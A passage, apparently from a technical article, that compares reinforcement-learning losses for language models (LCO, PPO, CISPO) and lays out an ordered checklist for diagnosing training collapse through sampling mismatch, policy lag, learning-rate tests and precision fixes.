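| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8% | 24.7% | 25.6% |
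| Mistral-3-3B | 26.4% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

Only the Qwen model gained much. LCO also had more information in these tests, since it received an advantage for every token in the vocabulary, while standard PPO uses only the sampled token. When limited to sampled tokens, LCO still beat PPO by 48.8% to 41.3% on the MATH500 benchmark with a small Qwen model.

The baselines again used their original settings and TRL's defaults, and the paper reports no search for a better PPO learning rate. A late cut in the learning rate might stabilise a run that becomes unstable after 6,000 steps. The researchers say that the shape of the loss isn't the only cause of instability and that LCO doesn't remove the others, including mismatch and noisy advantages.

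Tuning can close large gaps between methods. CISPO clearly beat DAPO in Khatri and colleagues' early tests, but the two had similar estimated final pass rates in their full recipe. The researchers still preferred CISPO because it learned faster and was less sensitive to its clipping setting. Those are good practical reasons to change the loss, but they don't show that the old loss can't work. A fair trial gives both losses the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate.

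### When to move on, and in what order

Three tests can justify changing the algorithm, software or architecture, rather than just the settings and data. The first two are easy enough to run alongside the checks on response endings, though the repairs may have to wait.

1. **Compare probabilities before any update.** Copy the weights to the generation program, generate about 100 responses and calculate δ for every token. Ratios far from 1 at this stage can't come from the learning rate of the next update. Rule out a difference in temperature or other sampling settings first. A few large values are common with ordinary software, so a high average or many outliers matters more than a single extreme token.
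2. **Track mismatch at a constant policy lag.** Policy lag is the number of updates between the policy that wrote a response and the one now training on it. More lag also moves the ratios, so repeat the first test every 50 steps with no lag, the same prompts and the same length limit. If δ keeps rising, the software is contributing to the problem. One run at half the learning rate is still worthwhile, because smaller updates can also slow the rise.
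3. **Check whether the collapse survives the ordinary remedies.** A change of algorithm is reasonable if the run still fails with a learning rate ten times lower, correct stopping and clean preference data. It needs enough steps at the lower rate to show that the collapse hasn't merely been delayed.

If either of the first two tests points to mismatch, software fixes should come before β, length rules and the data audit. The sensible order is to match the sampling settings, use a 32-bit output layer, add routing replay if the model is a mixture of experts, and then switch to FP16. If these changes aren't enough, a short run with deterministic kernels can confirm the diagnosis.

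The next thing to change is the loss function. Truncated importance sampling is the natural place to start, because it adds one weight to the existing loss and several teams have tested it. Score centering makes sense if the generation program has to run at very low precision. LCO is a bigger change and fits best when δ is small but gradients from tokens with negative advantages keep spiking.

Before replacing the architecture, the team can train a small dense model with the same prompts, reward model and software. If that run fails in the same way, the architecture probably isn't the cause. If the dense model stays stable while the mixture-of-experts model fails even with routing replay and a tuned loss, a change of architecture is worth making. Before committing to the switch, the team should confirm the result with a dense model similar to the mixture-of-experts model in size and response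 length, since a small model with short answers might have been stable anyway.
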